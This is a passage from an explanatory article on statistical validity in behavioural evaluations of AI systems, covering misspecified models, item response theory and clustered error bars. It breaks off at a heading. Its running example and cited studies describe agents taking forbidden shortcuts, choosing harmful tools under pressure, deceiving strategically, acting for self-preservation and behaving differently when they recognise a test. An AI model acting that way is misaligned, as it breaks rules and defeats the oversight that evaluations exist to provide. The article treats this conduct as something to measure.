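# Validity of behavioural evaluations of AI systems when every model of their behaviour is wrong

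## Behavioural tests and the models used to read them

In a behavioural evaluation, evaluators give an AI system a set of tasks, record what it does, and infer something about it from the record. They may want to know about an ability (whether it can repair faulty software), a tendency (how often it breaks a rule when that saves time), a preference, or how it will behave once people use it for real work. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, define AI evaluation as measuring and anticipating the behavioural properties of AI systems, and their effects on society, to inform decisions about their use. They leave out interpretability, the study of a system's inner workings.

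Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) define "behaviour" in *Position* as patterns of action that arise from the interaction between an agent and its environment. A test result therefore describes the whole set-up, and changing the instructions, the tools or the software that runs the agent may change the behaviour.

Tests of tendencies often tempt the system to misbehave. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an agent a clear objective and two tools that would achieve it, a safe one that needs some preparatory steps and a harmful one that is quicker. In the runs under pressure, the benchmark makes the safe tool return an error every time, adds messages that press the agent to finish, and counts how often the agent turns to the harmful tool.

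### Why a record of runs needs a model

Suppose an AI system answers 150 of 200 questions correctly. If the marking is right, the evaluator can report that score without any statistical theory. But evaluators usually want to claim more than this, such as that the system would score about 75% again tomorrow or on other questions of the same kind, or that it is better than a rival that scored 72%. To make any of these claims, the evaluator has to assume something about how the observed runs relate to runs that were not observed.

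*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that a single reported percentage tends to blur. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two AI systems may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work. More attempts at the same tasks can make the uncertainty about the benchmark's own average as small as one likes, but the uncertainty about tasks outside it remains (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*). Extra attempts also cannot correct an unrepresentative choice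 of tasks.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) includes an experiment that shows how much the assumption can matter. An AI system attempts each task five times, and the evaluator wants to estimate how often it would succeed 60 times out of 60. One approach is to raise each task's observed success rate to the 60th power. This treats a system that succeeds in all five attempts as certain to succeed 60 times in a row. Yet a system with a true success rate of 95% gets five out of five about three-quarters of the time, and 60 out of 60 less than 5% of the time.

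Tironi and colleagues instead assumed that success rates across tasks follow a smooth curve (a Beta distribution or a mixture of several), fitted it to all the counts together and calculated the answer from the fit. On 3,600 graduate-level questions, the average error over two measures of repeated success fell from 13.65 percentage points to 1.42, measured against an estimate from 80 recorded attempts per task. When they already had as many attempts as a measure required, direct estimates were more accurate than the fitted curve. The model therefore helped when extrapolating to more attempts than they had, which is also where an evaluator is least able to check it.

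Interpreting the raw shares also required assuming that five attempts reveal a task's true rate. People rarely write such assumptions down. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes a recurring failure in which an organisation measures a metric consistently and reports it accurately, but the number doesn't identify the capability at issue because nobody defined or validated the assumptions connecting the observation to the claim.

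### Models of behaviour and the truth

From here on, "model" means a set of probability distributions indexed by parameters, as it does in statistics. The system under test, which people in AI usually call a "model", is called an "AI system" here. An evaluator who uses a model of behaviour assumes that it contains the distribution that produces the test results.

The **data-generating process** is whatever produces the results. Write y for the results and t for their true distribution:

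y ~ t

For a language-model agent, t covers the randomness in the system's own output, the selection of the tasks, the behaviour of the tools and any inconsistency in the marking. The phrase "data-generating process" is an idealisation. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) objects that it makes "Nature" sound like the operator of a simulator, and instead treats the process as the beliefs a decision maker would hold about the data after unlimited reflection. The literal reading suits AI systems better than most subjects, since many of them choose their words with a random-number generator, but it suits the selection of tasks less well, because people often just use the tasks they happen to think of.

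The **likelihood** is the probability that a model gives to the observed results, considered as a function of the model's parameters, θ:

L(θ) = m(y | θ)

If a system succeeds on three of ten independent runs of one task, the likelihood of that particular sequence of results under a model with a single success rate θ is θ³(1 − θ)⁷. This is about 0.0022 for a rate of 30% and 0.0010 for a rate of 50%, so the data favour 30% over 50% by a factor of a little over two. The probability that the rate is 30% is a different quantity, because it also depends on what the evaluator believed before the runs.

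**Misspecification** means that no setting of the parameters gives the true distribution:

m(· | θ) ≠ t for every θ

An evaluator with a correct model can reduce estimation error by doing more runs. More runs don't remove the error caused by a misspecified model, because the estimate only gets closer to the best-fitting parameter value, the one whose distribution is nearest to the true distribution, and no parameter value matches the true distribution exactly.

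"Nearest" needs a measure of distance, and the usual one is the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, the average loss in log probability from predicting with a distribution q when t is true:

KL(t, q) = Σ t(y) · log[t(y) / q(y)]

The sum runs over all possible results. If an agent breaks a rule in 30% of runs and the forecast is 10%, the divergence is about 0.15 per run, in natural logarithms. If the true rate is 10% and the forecast is 30%, it is about 0.12, so the measure is not symmetrical. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it becomes infinite if the forecaster gives zero probability to a result that does happen.

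Evaluators often have several candidate models, m₁, m₂ and so on. The statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith (1994) gave names to the possible relations between such a list and the truth. In the **M-closed** setting one of the candidates is true, though nobody knows which:

m_k(· | θ) = t for some candidate k and some θ

In the **M-open** setting none of them is:

m_k(· | θ) ≠ t for every candidate k and every θ

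Bernardo and Smith also had a third category, M-complete. As Yao (2019) describes it in *Bayesian Aggregation*, a problem is M-complete when the true model is not on the list but the analyst can state a belief about it, and uses the listed models because they are easier to compute or explain. Under this definition, a problem is M-open only if the analyst cannot write down the true model at all. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) uses the simpler division, in which every list without the true model is M-open, and this is the sense that matters for most evaluations.

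The same survey notes that most theoretical results concern the M-closed setting, although the M-open one is more realistic in economics. Yao argues more generally that, outside rare situations such as computer simulations, there is little reason to believe that even a flexible model reflects the truth. AI agents are unlikely to be an exception. The distinction between the two settings matters in practice because the usual interpretation of some common tools, including Bayes factors, depends on the M-closed assumption.

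### Wrong for which purpose

The statistician George Box wrote in 1976 that all models are wrong. The better-known version is from his 1987 book with Norman Draper, "Essentially, all models are wrong, but some are useful." David Cox, another statistician, objected in 1995 that the remark does not help much, because the word "model" already implies simplification.

The remark that every model is wrong applies equally to every analysis, so it doesn't help an evaluator decide which analyses to reject and which to rely on. The evaluator needs to know whether a model of the system's behaviour is wrong in a way that affects the conclusion. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) builds this into its definition of inferential validity, which requires evidence and defensible assumptions to support a specified claim for its intended use. Under that definition,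 nobody can certify a model in general, because validity depends on the claim and its use.

Evaluators commonly calculate the error margin on a test score by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. This treats the questions as a random draw from a larger population. In its comparison of methods, NIST finds that the resulting intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across that population. The same intervals, calculated from the same data, are too wide for benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed. An evaluator who uses them may miss a real difference between two AI systems on that benchmark.

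### The item response model

Much of the work on abilities relies on one family of models, which comes from psychometrics, the science of testing people. An item response model relates the chance of success to the ability of whoever takes the test and the difficulty of the task, or "item":

success probability = logistic(a(ability − difficulty))

Here logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The positive number a is the task's discrimination, which sets how steep the curve is. A system whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a = 1 and 95% of the time if a = 3. Evaluators can't observe ability, difficulty or discrimination directly. In the classical approach, they estimate all three together from a table of which systems succeeded at which tasks.

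*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies this curve to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. The researchers fitted it to 1,324 scores of 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare systems that had never taken the same test. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. They therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero.

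They also say openly that the model is wrong. It requires a single number to capture a system's capabilities, "which is of course not the case", and they chose it mainly for its simplicity. In their own results, several of Anthropic's Claude systems did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. Such errors may be tolerable for someone following progress over several years, but they are more worrying for someone choosing a system for image work.

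For tendencies the S-shape itself is doubtful, because more is not always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The second option has the highest expected value, $15. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, so both fail, for opposite reasons. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues accordingly multiply two logistic curves, one rising and one falling:

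success probability = A · logistic(a(tendency − lower limit)) · logistic(a(upper limit − tendency))

The resulting curve is hill-shaped, and the scaling factor A sets its peak to 1. The rising and falling curves are made steeper for narrow intervals, which keeps the probability near 50% at the two limits. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve drops out, leaving the ordinary item response model. An evaluator who fitted the ordinary model to the gambling question would assume that greater caution can only help, or only hurt, and no amount of data on that question would remove the assumption.

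### A running example

A much simpler case shows most of what can go wrong. An evaluator wants to know how readily an agent takes a forbidden shortcut. She writes 100 prompts, each giving the agent a task and an opportunity to cheat, and runs the agent 10 times on each. The agent takes the shortcut in 160 of the 1,000 runs.

She assumes that every run, whatever the prompt, has the same unknown chance of ending in the shortcut, and that the runs are independent of one another. In truth the prompts fall into two halves:

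| | Prompts | Runs | Chance of the shortcut in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's model | all 100 | 1,000 | one constant rate, r |
| Truth, first half | 50 | 500 | 2% |
| Truth, second half | 50 | 500 | 30% |

Runs on the same prompt are independent, given that prompt's rate. The total of 160 shortcuts matches the expected number, 10 from the first half and 150 from the second. The evaluator has the count for each prompt, from 0 to 10, but does not know that there are two kinds of prompt. Her model is misspecified because it has a single rate r, whereas the rate is 2% for one kind and 30% for the other.

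The example is artificial because the truth is stipulated, which makes it possible to calculate exactly how far off each conclusion is, but its structure is ordinary. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate their framework with a similar mixture, in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of the population and 80% of the time on another that makes up the rest, for an overall rate of 35%. In their framework, each prompt has a fixed success rate, and only the outcome varies between repeated attempts. Tironi and colleagues also separate the randomness within a prompt from the differences between prompts. The evaluator's constant rate accounts only for the randomness within a prompt.

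### The order of the steps

NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark tests has three stages, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists as defining the objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The modelling questions come up mostly in the first and last of these. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report evaluations, asks evaluators to explain what they assumed about the distribution of the results and the dependence between them, how they checked it, and how a violation would change the interpretation. In practice this means something like the following sequence, with a return to an earlier step whenever a later one turns up a problem:

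1. State the claim, including the exact quantity that the test has to establish, before choosing a model.
2. Fit a model, and work out what its estimates refer to if the model is wrong.
3. Check whether the fitted model can reproduce the behaviour on record.
4. Compare it with rival models, bearing in mind that all of them may be false.
5. Draw the conclusion the test was for, such as a ranking of AI systems or an inference about what a system prefers.
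6. Decide how far that conclusion extends to prompts, tools and users that were not part of the test.

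## Stating the claim and the assumptions it needs

The evaluator in the running example has one record, 160 shortcuts in 1,000 runs. She could make several different claims about it in her report, depending on how much she is willing to assume beyond the record.

| Kind of claim | In the example | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on these runs | The agent took the shortcut in 16% of the recorded runs | The marking is correct |
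| Average over a population of tests | It takes the shortcut in about 16% of runs on prompts of this sort | The 100 prompts represent a stated population |
| Latent ability or tendency | It has a moderate tendency to cheat | One underlying quantity accounts for its behaviour across prompts |
| Preference or goal | It puts saving time above obeying the rule | Its choices follow from stable aims and a correct grasp of the options |
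| Behaviour in new conditions | It will cheat about as often when customers use it | Whatever produced the results stays the same, or changes in a known way |

The order is only rough, and an evaluator doesn't have to establish each claim before making the one below it. For example, an evaluator can start a forecast about customers from an average over prompts without mentioning tendencies or goals.

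### Five claims from the same runs

An evaluator needs little more than a definition of "shortcut" and correct marking to report the rate of shortcuts in the recorded runs. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing AI systems in business use, treats its reported score as a census of a fixed bank of tasks, with no sampling error, and states that the score supports no conclusions about business tasks outside that bank. Even a score this narrow applies only to a particular set-up. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) notes that the set-up includes the version of the benchmark, the computing budget, the judge and the date.

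To infer a population average from the record, the evaluator has to make assumptions about sampling. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions under which the average error on a test estimates the expected error on new cases: the test data are independent of the systems under test, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The evaluator in the example wrote her prompts herself, so the second condition fails unless she can argue that they resemble some population. She also has to specify which population, because the same runs can support one score for the observed mix of tasks and another for a stated target mix, and the ranking of systems may differ between the two (*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, 2026).

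Someone who claims that an AI system has a latent ability or tendency assumes that something in the system, which nobody observes directly, explains its results across many tasks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks with the same label behave as if they measured one thing. They ran 53 AI systems on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks for technical reasons, and compared how the other 48 ranked the systems. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, rankings from benchmarks with the same label often agreed weakly, with correlations frequently near zero or negative.

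Desai and colleagues also fitted item response models to pairs of benchmarks, once with a single ability per system and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They compared the two on answers held back from the fitting, using the AUC, the chance that a fitted model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. For benchmarks with the same label, separate abilities raised the AUC by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. The gain was 0.062 when one benchmark tested refusal of harmful requests and the other tested over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

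These are modest gains, and Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement may reflect a concept with several parts rather than a badly built test. Either way, an evaluator has little justification for reporting a single "safety tendency". For capabilities, the problem is more what to call the score. Reasoning benchmarks and knowledge benchmarks ranked the systems about as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did, so a single capability score may predict the answers well enough and still have an arbitrary label.

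A claim about a preference or goal needs a decision model, which connects aims to actions. In the example, half of the prompts have a shortcut rate of 30%. Their wording may leave it unclear that the shortcut is forbidden. The agent would then be misreading the instructions, and its counts would be the same as those of an agent that understood the rule and broke it to save time. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, where they rated 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence of the properties they assessed, but they could not settle whether the systems were pursuing a goal or matching patterns in artificial prompts.

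A claim about new conditions also assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the test. This assumption could fail if customers bring kinds of task that the test didn't contain, or if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Test results can't establish the assumption, because any finite set of results also fits a system that would act quite differently on every untested prompt. None of the 19 studies was rated high for external validity, the extent to which findings carry over to other settings. The ratings are the majority judgements of three of the researchers and concern AI systems available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues add that a realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly, in which case better experimental design would not solve this problem.

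### Quantities that exist without the model

Before fitting anything, the evaluator should ask whether she can define her target quantity without mentioning a model of behaviour. She can do so for an average over a stated population of prompts:

average = Σ w(x) · p(x)

Here x is a prompt in the population, w(x) is its share of the population, and p(x) is the chance that the agent, in a fixed set-up, takes the shortcut on that prompt. An average like this is a **model-free** target quantity, meaning that it has a value whichever model the evaluator fits, even a false one. It still involves assumptions, because someone has to choose the weights and decide what counts as a shortcut.

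If the population contains the two kinds of prompt in equal numbers, the average is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%. The evaluator's constant-rate model gives the right answer here even though it is false. If 80% of the population is instead of the low-rate kind, the true average is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%, but her model still gives 16% because it treats all prompts alike. Her estimate is about twice the true average, but that average is still well defined, and she could get close to it by working out which prompts are of which kind and reweighting them.

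A **model-bound** target quantity exists only inside a model. An example is the tendency score in an item response model, which is defined as the number that, combined with a prompt's resistance to cheating, gives the probability of cheating through an S-shaped curve. The original agent cheats 2% of the time on half of the prompts and 30% on the other half, and a second agent might have the opposite rates. If the model gives each agent a single score, and the probability of cheating rises with that score on every prompt, then the agent with the higher score must cheat more often on every prompt. No pair of scores can reproduce these two agents' behaviour, because each cheats more than the other on half of the prompts.

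The fitting software would still return scores, and by symmetry they would be about equal. But the agents don't have the same tendency to cheat in any sense that would help someone choose between them. Their average cheating rates are still well defined. Both are 16% on an even mix of prompts, but on the population with 80% of the original agent's low-rate prompts, the original agent averages 7.6% and the other 24.4%. The question of which agent has the greater tendency has no answer until the evaluator adopts a different model, perhaps one with two tendencies.

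Some quantities are harder to classify. One is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which evaluators estimate that an AI system succeeds half the time. It concerns observable successes, but evaluators usually take it from a fitted curve.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between a criterion, such as accuracy on a particular textbook's questions, which evaluators can measure directly, and a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, which they can measure only through proxies. The two distinctions don't match exactly. An evaluator may define "reasoning" as the average score on a stated population of puzzles. That average is model-free, but many people would deny that it is reasoning.

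*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators who restrict themselves to model-free quantities miss what users want. Users care whether a system can do mathematics, because this general capability determines whether it can file taxes or price insurance, and benchmarks only estimate it. Salaudeen and colleagues offer a partial answer, drawn from the psychometricians Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen. If accuracy on olympiad problems reliably predicts accuracy on textbook linear algebra, an evaluator can use it for that prediction without settling what mathematical reasoning is. A set of tested predictions about named tasks can therefore often replace a claim about ability. This fails when the future uses are too varied to name in advance, which is common with general-purpose systems.

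### Matching evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues propose that the further a claim goes beyond what the evaluator measured, the more evidence it needs. They apply this rule to GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim that a system can answer graduate-level questions of this kind, an evaluator mainly has to show that the questions cover the subject and that the result holds outside the test. To claim that it can answer scientific questions in general, she also has to show that GPQA scores predict some outside standard, such as results on real graduate examinations. A claim about general reasoning also requires evidence that the score tracks reasoning and not memorised knowledge. This is a framework for arguing about validity, and Salaudeen and colleagues describe their grades for the GPQA claims as subjective.

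Freiesleben and Zezulka put the same idea in logical form:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measured performance of a set of systems F, A is the added assumptions and I is the inference. M(F) and A together must imply I. If the evidence for an assumption is weak, the evaluator should narrow I until it no longer depends on that assumption.

Freiesleben and Zezulka use the example of ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark on which the reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original procedure, the systems did about 11–14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Other image collections gave a similar result. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which systems are better at image classification in general, but not claims about their error rates. Even the claims about which systems are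 better have limits, because the gains from one system to the next shrank when experts relabelled the images and allowed several correct labels for each.

A claim that an AI system lacks an ability needs its own assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as their school grades, from years of survey data. The best score on any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The low scores could mean that lives are inherently unpredictable or that the data were inadequate. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the data set was small, and that later interviews turned up influences the survey had missed, including one child's strong support from people outside her immediate family. An evaluator who infers from failed runs that an AI system lacks an ability similarly has to rule out other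 explanations, such as poor instructions or missing tools.

Published benchmarks often leave this work undone. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences:

| What the reviewers looked for | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon that the benchmark measures | 78.2% of benchmarks |
| Used a contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition |
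| Drew at least some test items at random from a defined space | 17.1% of benchmarks |
| Compared results with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% of benchmarks |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures the phenomenon | 53.4% of benchmarks |

Multiplied together, the figures on definitions imply that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition of what they measured. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), a press release about the review, goes further and says that around half aimed at abstract ideas without clearly defining them. The reviewers mostly found a milder fault, which was that people dispute the definitions. The 53.4% may make the field look better than it is, because the reviewers counted a benchmark's creators merely suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better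 as evidence. Missing error margins would matter little if the articles only reported scores on fixed questions, but they matter a great deal when someone concludes that one AI system reasons better than another.

The exact percentages are uncertain. One main reviewer coded each article in Bean and colleagues' review, and agreement on the 46 articles coded twice was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Correcting for these limitations seems unlikely to raise the 16% to a majority.

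### Reporting only what happened

An evaluator might try to avoid these difficulties by publishing only the record. "The agent took the shortcut in 160 of 1,000 runs" is true even if every model of the agent's behaviour is wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that people can measure without evaluating, and that raw scores are useful for finding patterns or developing better metrics.

People rarely want the record for its own sake. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss WeatherBench, a weather forecasting benchmark with carefully collected data and well-chosen tasks. GraphCast, a machine-learning system, beat a leading operational forecasting system on several of its main measures. An energy company still could not conclude that it should switch, because the standard scores penalise missed storms too lightly and GraphCast doesn't supply the uncertainty estimates that energy planning depends on.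 The scores accurately described GraphCast's performance on the benchmark, but the company could not learn from them alone what would follow from relying on its forecasts.

Comparing systems also goes beyond describing them. Although *IBIB* insists on a census, it ranks one system above another only where an interval for the difference between them excludes zero, and an interval needs a sampling distribution. Regulators face the same problem, because the EU's AI Act, as Salaudeen and colleagues point out, names benchmarks among the indicators for classifying general-purpose systems by systemic risk.

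A purely descriptive report leaves readers to draw the inference, and they usually know less about the prompts than the evaluator does. Such a report also can't give every reader the same answer. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend fixing the acceptable risk in advance and demanding stronger evidence where the possible harm is greater. The same result may therefore justify releasing a system for puzzle games but not for medical triage. In the running example, the evaluator would help most by publishing the counts for each prompt and naming the population she has in mind. Readers with a different population in mind could then reweight the counts, if the test included the kinds of prompt they care about.

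## What a wrong model estimates

The evaluator fits her constant-rate model to the 1,000 runs and gets 16%. The agent has no single rate, because it takes the shortcut in 2% of runs on half of the prompts and 30% on the other half. She would still get close to 16% if she ran the agent on thousands more prompts with an equal mix of the same two kinds.

### Where the estimate settles

Maximum likelihood picks the parameter value under which the observed results are most probable. The algebra is easier with logarithms, averaged over the n results:

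average log-likelihood = (1/n) Σ log m(yᵢ | θ)

As n grows, this average approaches its expected value under the true distribution t. That expected value splits into two parts:

E[log m(y | θ)] = E[log t(y)] − KL(t, m(· | θ))

The first term doesn't contain θ, so the θ that maximizes the left side also minimizes the KL divergence. This θ is the true parameter if the model is correct and the best-fitting parameter if it is misspecified.

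For the constant-rate model, the average log-likelihood is 0.16 log r + 0.84 log(1 − r). Its slope is zero where 0.16/r = 0.84/(1 − r), which gives r = 16%.

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, gave this result its standard form in econometrics and credited earlier work by Robert Berk and Peter Huber. White also warns in the abstract that the estimator's limit, though well defined, may not be the quantity the analyst wanted, which matters a great deal for evaluations.

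Bayesian fitting leads to the same estimate. The posterior odds between two parameter values are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which grows exponentially with the amount of data. In the example, the average log-likelihood per run is only 0.017 higher for a rate of 16% than for a rate of 10%. Over 1,000 runs, this difference gives a likelihood ratio of about 30 million, so an evaluator whose prior favoured 10% by a thousand to one would still end up close to 16%.

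An exception occurs when several parameter values fit equally well. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior then concentrates on a set that may contain more than one point, and need not converge to any fixed distribution over that set. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, found that exponential models avoid this problem under mild assumptions. The constant-rate model is an exponential model, so the evaluator need not worry about ties.

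### The estimate depends on the mix of tests

The divergence is an average over prompts, so the best-fitting rate moves when the mix of prompts changes. The table gives the average divergence per run between each prompt's true rate and a single assumed rate, for three mixes:

| Assumed rate | 90% low-rate prompts | Even mix | 90% high-rate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | **0.043** | 0.173 | 0.302 |
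| 10% | 0.062 | 0.102 | 0.143 |
| 16% | 0.105 | **0.085** | 0.066 |
| 27.2% | 0.215 | 0.121 | **0.026** |

The best fit for each mix, shown in bold, is always the weighted average of the two rates. It is 4.8% if 90% of deployment prompts are of the low-rate kind, and 27.2% if 90% are of the high-rate kind. The agent is the same in all three columns, so an evaluator who calls 16% "the agent's cheating rate" is describing her choice of prompts as well as the agent.

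If the chance had been 16% on every prompt, as the constant-rate model assumes, the mix of prompts would not have mattered. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations I*, describe the same effect in linear regression, which fits a straight line to a relationship that may be curved. Suppose y = x² with no noise. The best-fitting line through points spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1 has a slope of 1, but between x = 1 and x = 2 the slope is 3. Analysts who trust a linear model usually treat the values of x as fixed and ignore how they arose. Buja and colleagues show that this is not legitimate when the line is only an approximation, because the slope then depends partly on the distribution of x.

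*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) suggests accepting such estimates as best approximations and using them to make predictions for populations, not for individual settings. This seems right for the 16%, which is a good prediction for a large batch of prompts with an even mix but a bad one for any particular prompt.

The mix of tasks can shift real scores too. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) simulated a 40-task test using published results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu picked a few repositories, each with an equal chance, and then picked tasks within them. Small repositories therefore counted for more than their share of the 500 tasks, and the average score was 3 to 4 percentage points lower than on the full benchmark, even though the AI systems' results on the individual tasks were the same.

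### Two error bars for the same 16%

The constant-rate model also supplies an error bar. If all 1,000 runs are independent and have the same chance of a shortcut, the standard error is

√(0.16 × 0.84 / 1,000) = 1.16 percentage points

and the 95% interval runs from 13.7% to 18.3%.

But the evaluator has only 100 prompts, and she wants to generalise to the population they came from. Suppose she drew them at random from a population with equal numbers of both kinds. A different draw might contain 55 high-rate prompts, or 43, and the total would move accordingly. Write p for a prompt's true rate. The variance of her estimate then has two components:

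- **Differences between prompts.** Each p is 14 points away from the average of 16%, so the variance of p is 0.14² = 0.0196. Averaging over 100 prompts leaves 0.0196 / 100 = 0.000196.
- **Randomness within prompts.** The average of p(1 − p) is (0.0196 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.1148. Averaging over 1,000 runs leaves 0.1148 / 1,000 = 0.000115.

The variances sum to 0.000311, which gives a standard error of 1.76 percentage points. The 95% interval now runs from 12.5% to 19.5%. If the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated the narrower interval each time, only about 80% of those intervals would contain the true average.

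*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) makes this split in general terms. One component comes from the randomness of the responses, and the other from variation in test conditions combined with misspecification. If the rate were constant, every prompt would have the same p and the second component would be zero.

The right error bar depends on how the evaluator chose the prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues for the principle that the sampling design determines whether to adjust for clusters, and that correlation within clusters is not by itself a reason to adjust. If she wants only the agent's average on these exact 100 prompts, the variance between prompts drops out and the standard error is √0.000115, or 1.07 points, so even the original 1.16 was slightly too wide.

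The same applies if she fixes the numbers of each kind in advance. Qiu did a comparable experiment with MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, grouped into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. The usual 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when each simulated test took all its problems from 12 of these groups, and 99% of the time when every test had the same mix of groups. An evaluator can fix the mix only if she knows what kinds of prompt there are.

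### Sandwich and clustered standard errors

There is a general way to calculate error bars without trusting the model that produced the estimate. For N independent units, here the prompts with ten runs each, the **sandwich** formula is

variance = (1/N) · V⁻¹ · J · V⁻¹

V is the curvature of the divergence around the best-fitting value, or how sharply the fit worsens as the parameter moves away from it. J measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies between prompts. If the model is correct, J equals V and the formula reduces to the ordinary 1/(NV). In the example, J is 2.31 times V because the counts vary more between prompts than they would at a constant rate. The standard error therefore grows by a factor of √2.31, or about 1.52, from 1.16 to 1.76.

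For an average score, the sandwich becomes the **clustered** standard error, which is easy to calculate by hand. The evaluator adds up the deviations within each prompt before squaring them:

variance = (1/1,000²) · Σ (shortcuts on the prompt − 1.6)²

The 1.6 is the number of shortcuts expected in ten runs at 16%. A prompt with no shortcuts adds 2.56 to the sum, and one with four adds 5.76. Prompts add about 3.11 on average, which again gives 1.76 points. This calculation uses only the counts, so she can do it without suspecting that there are two kinds of prompt.

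Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, did much to bring this method into language-model evaluation with *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller recommends clustering whenever the questions in a test come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error for an Anthropic system from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics questions in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

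An older formula from survey sampling explains why the correction varies so much. If each cluster has m results, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between clusters, the ordinary variance needs multiplying by the **design effect**:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In the running example, ρ is 0.0196 / 0.1344 = 0.146, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.146 = 2.31. When clusters are large, a modest correlation can greatly increase the variance of the estimate.

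Ordinary error bars can be too wide as well as too narrow. Buja and colleagues fitted a linear regression to data on homelessness in 505 districts of Los Angeles. The sandwich standard error was 1.84 times the ordinary one for the share of industrial property, and 0.58 times for median income. Industrial property looked like a clear predictor under the ordinary analysis, with an estimate 2.8 standard errors from zero, but using the sandwich standard error reduced that distance to 1.5.

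Bayesian intervals have the same problem. With a uniform prior on the constant rate, the evaluator's posterior has a standard deviation of 1.16 points, the same as the ordinary standard error. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that when the model is wrong, the posterior generally settles around the best-fitting value but may have the wrong width, however large the sample. In their simplest example, the analyst assumes normal data with a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 2, a nominal 95% interval covers the mean only 67% of the time. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proved a version that needs fewer technical assumptions, for models with a concave log-likelihood.

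### More runs or more prompts

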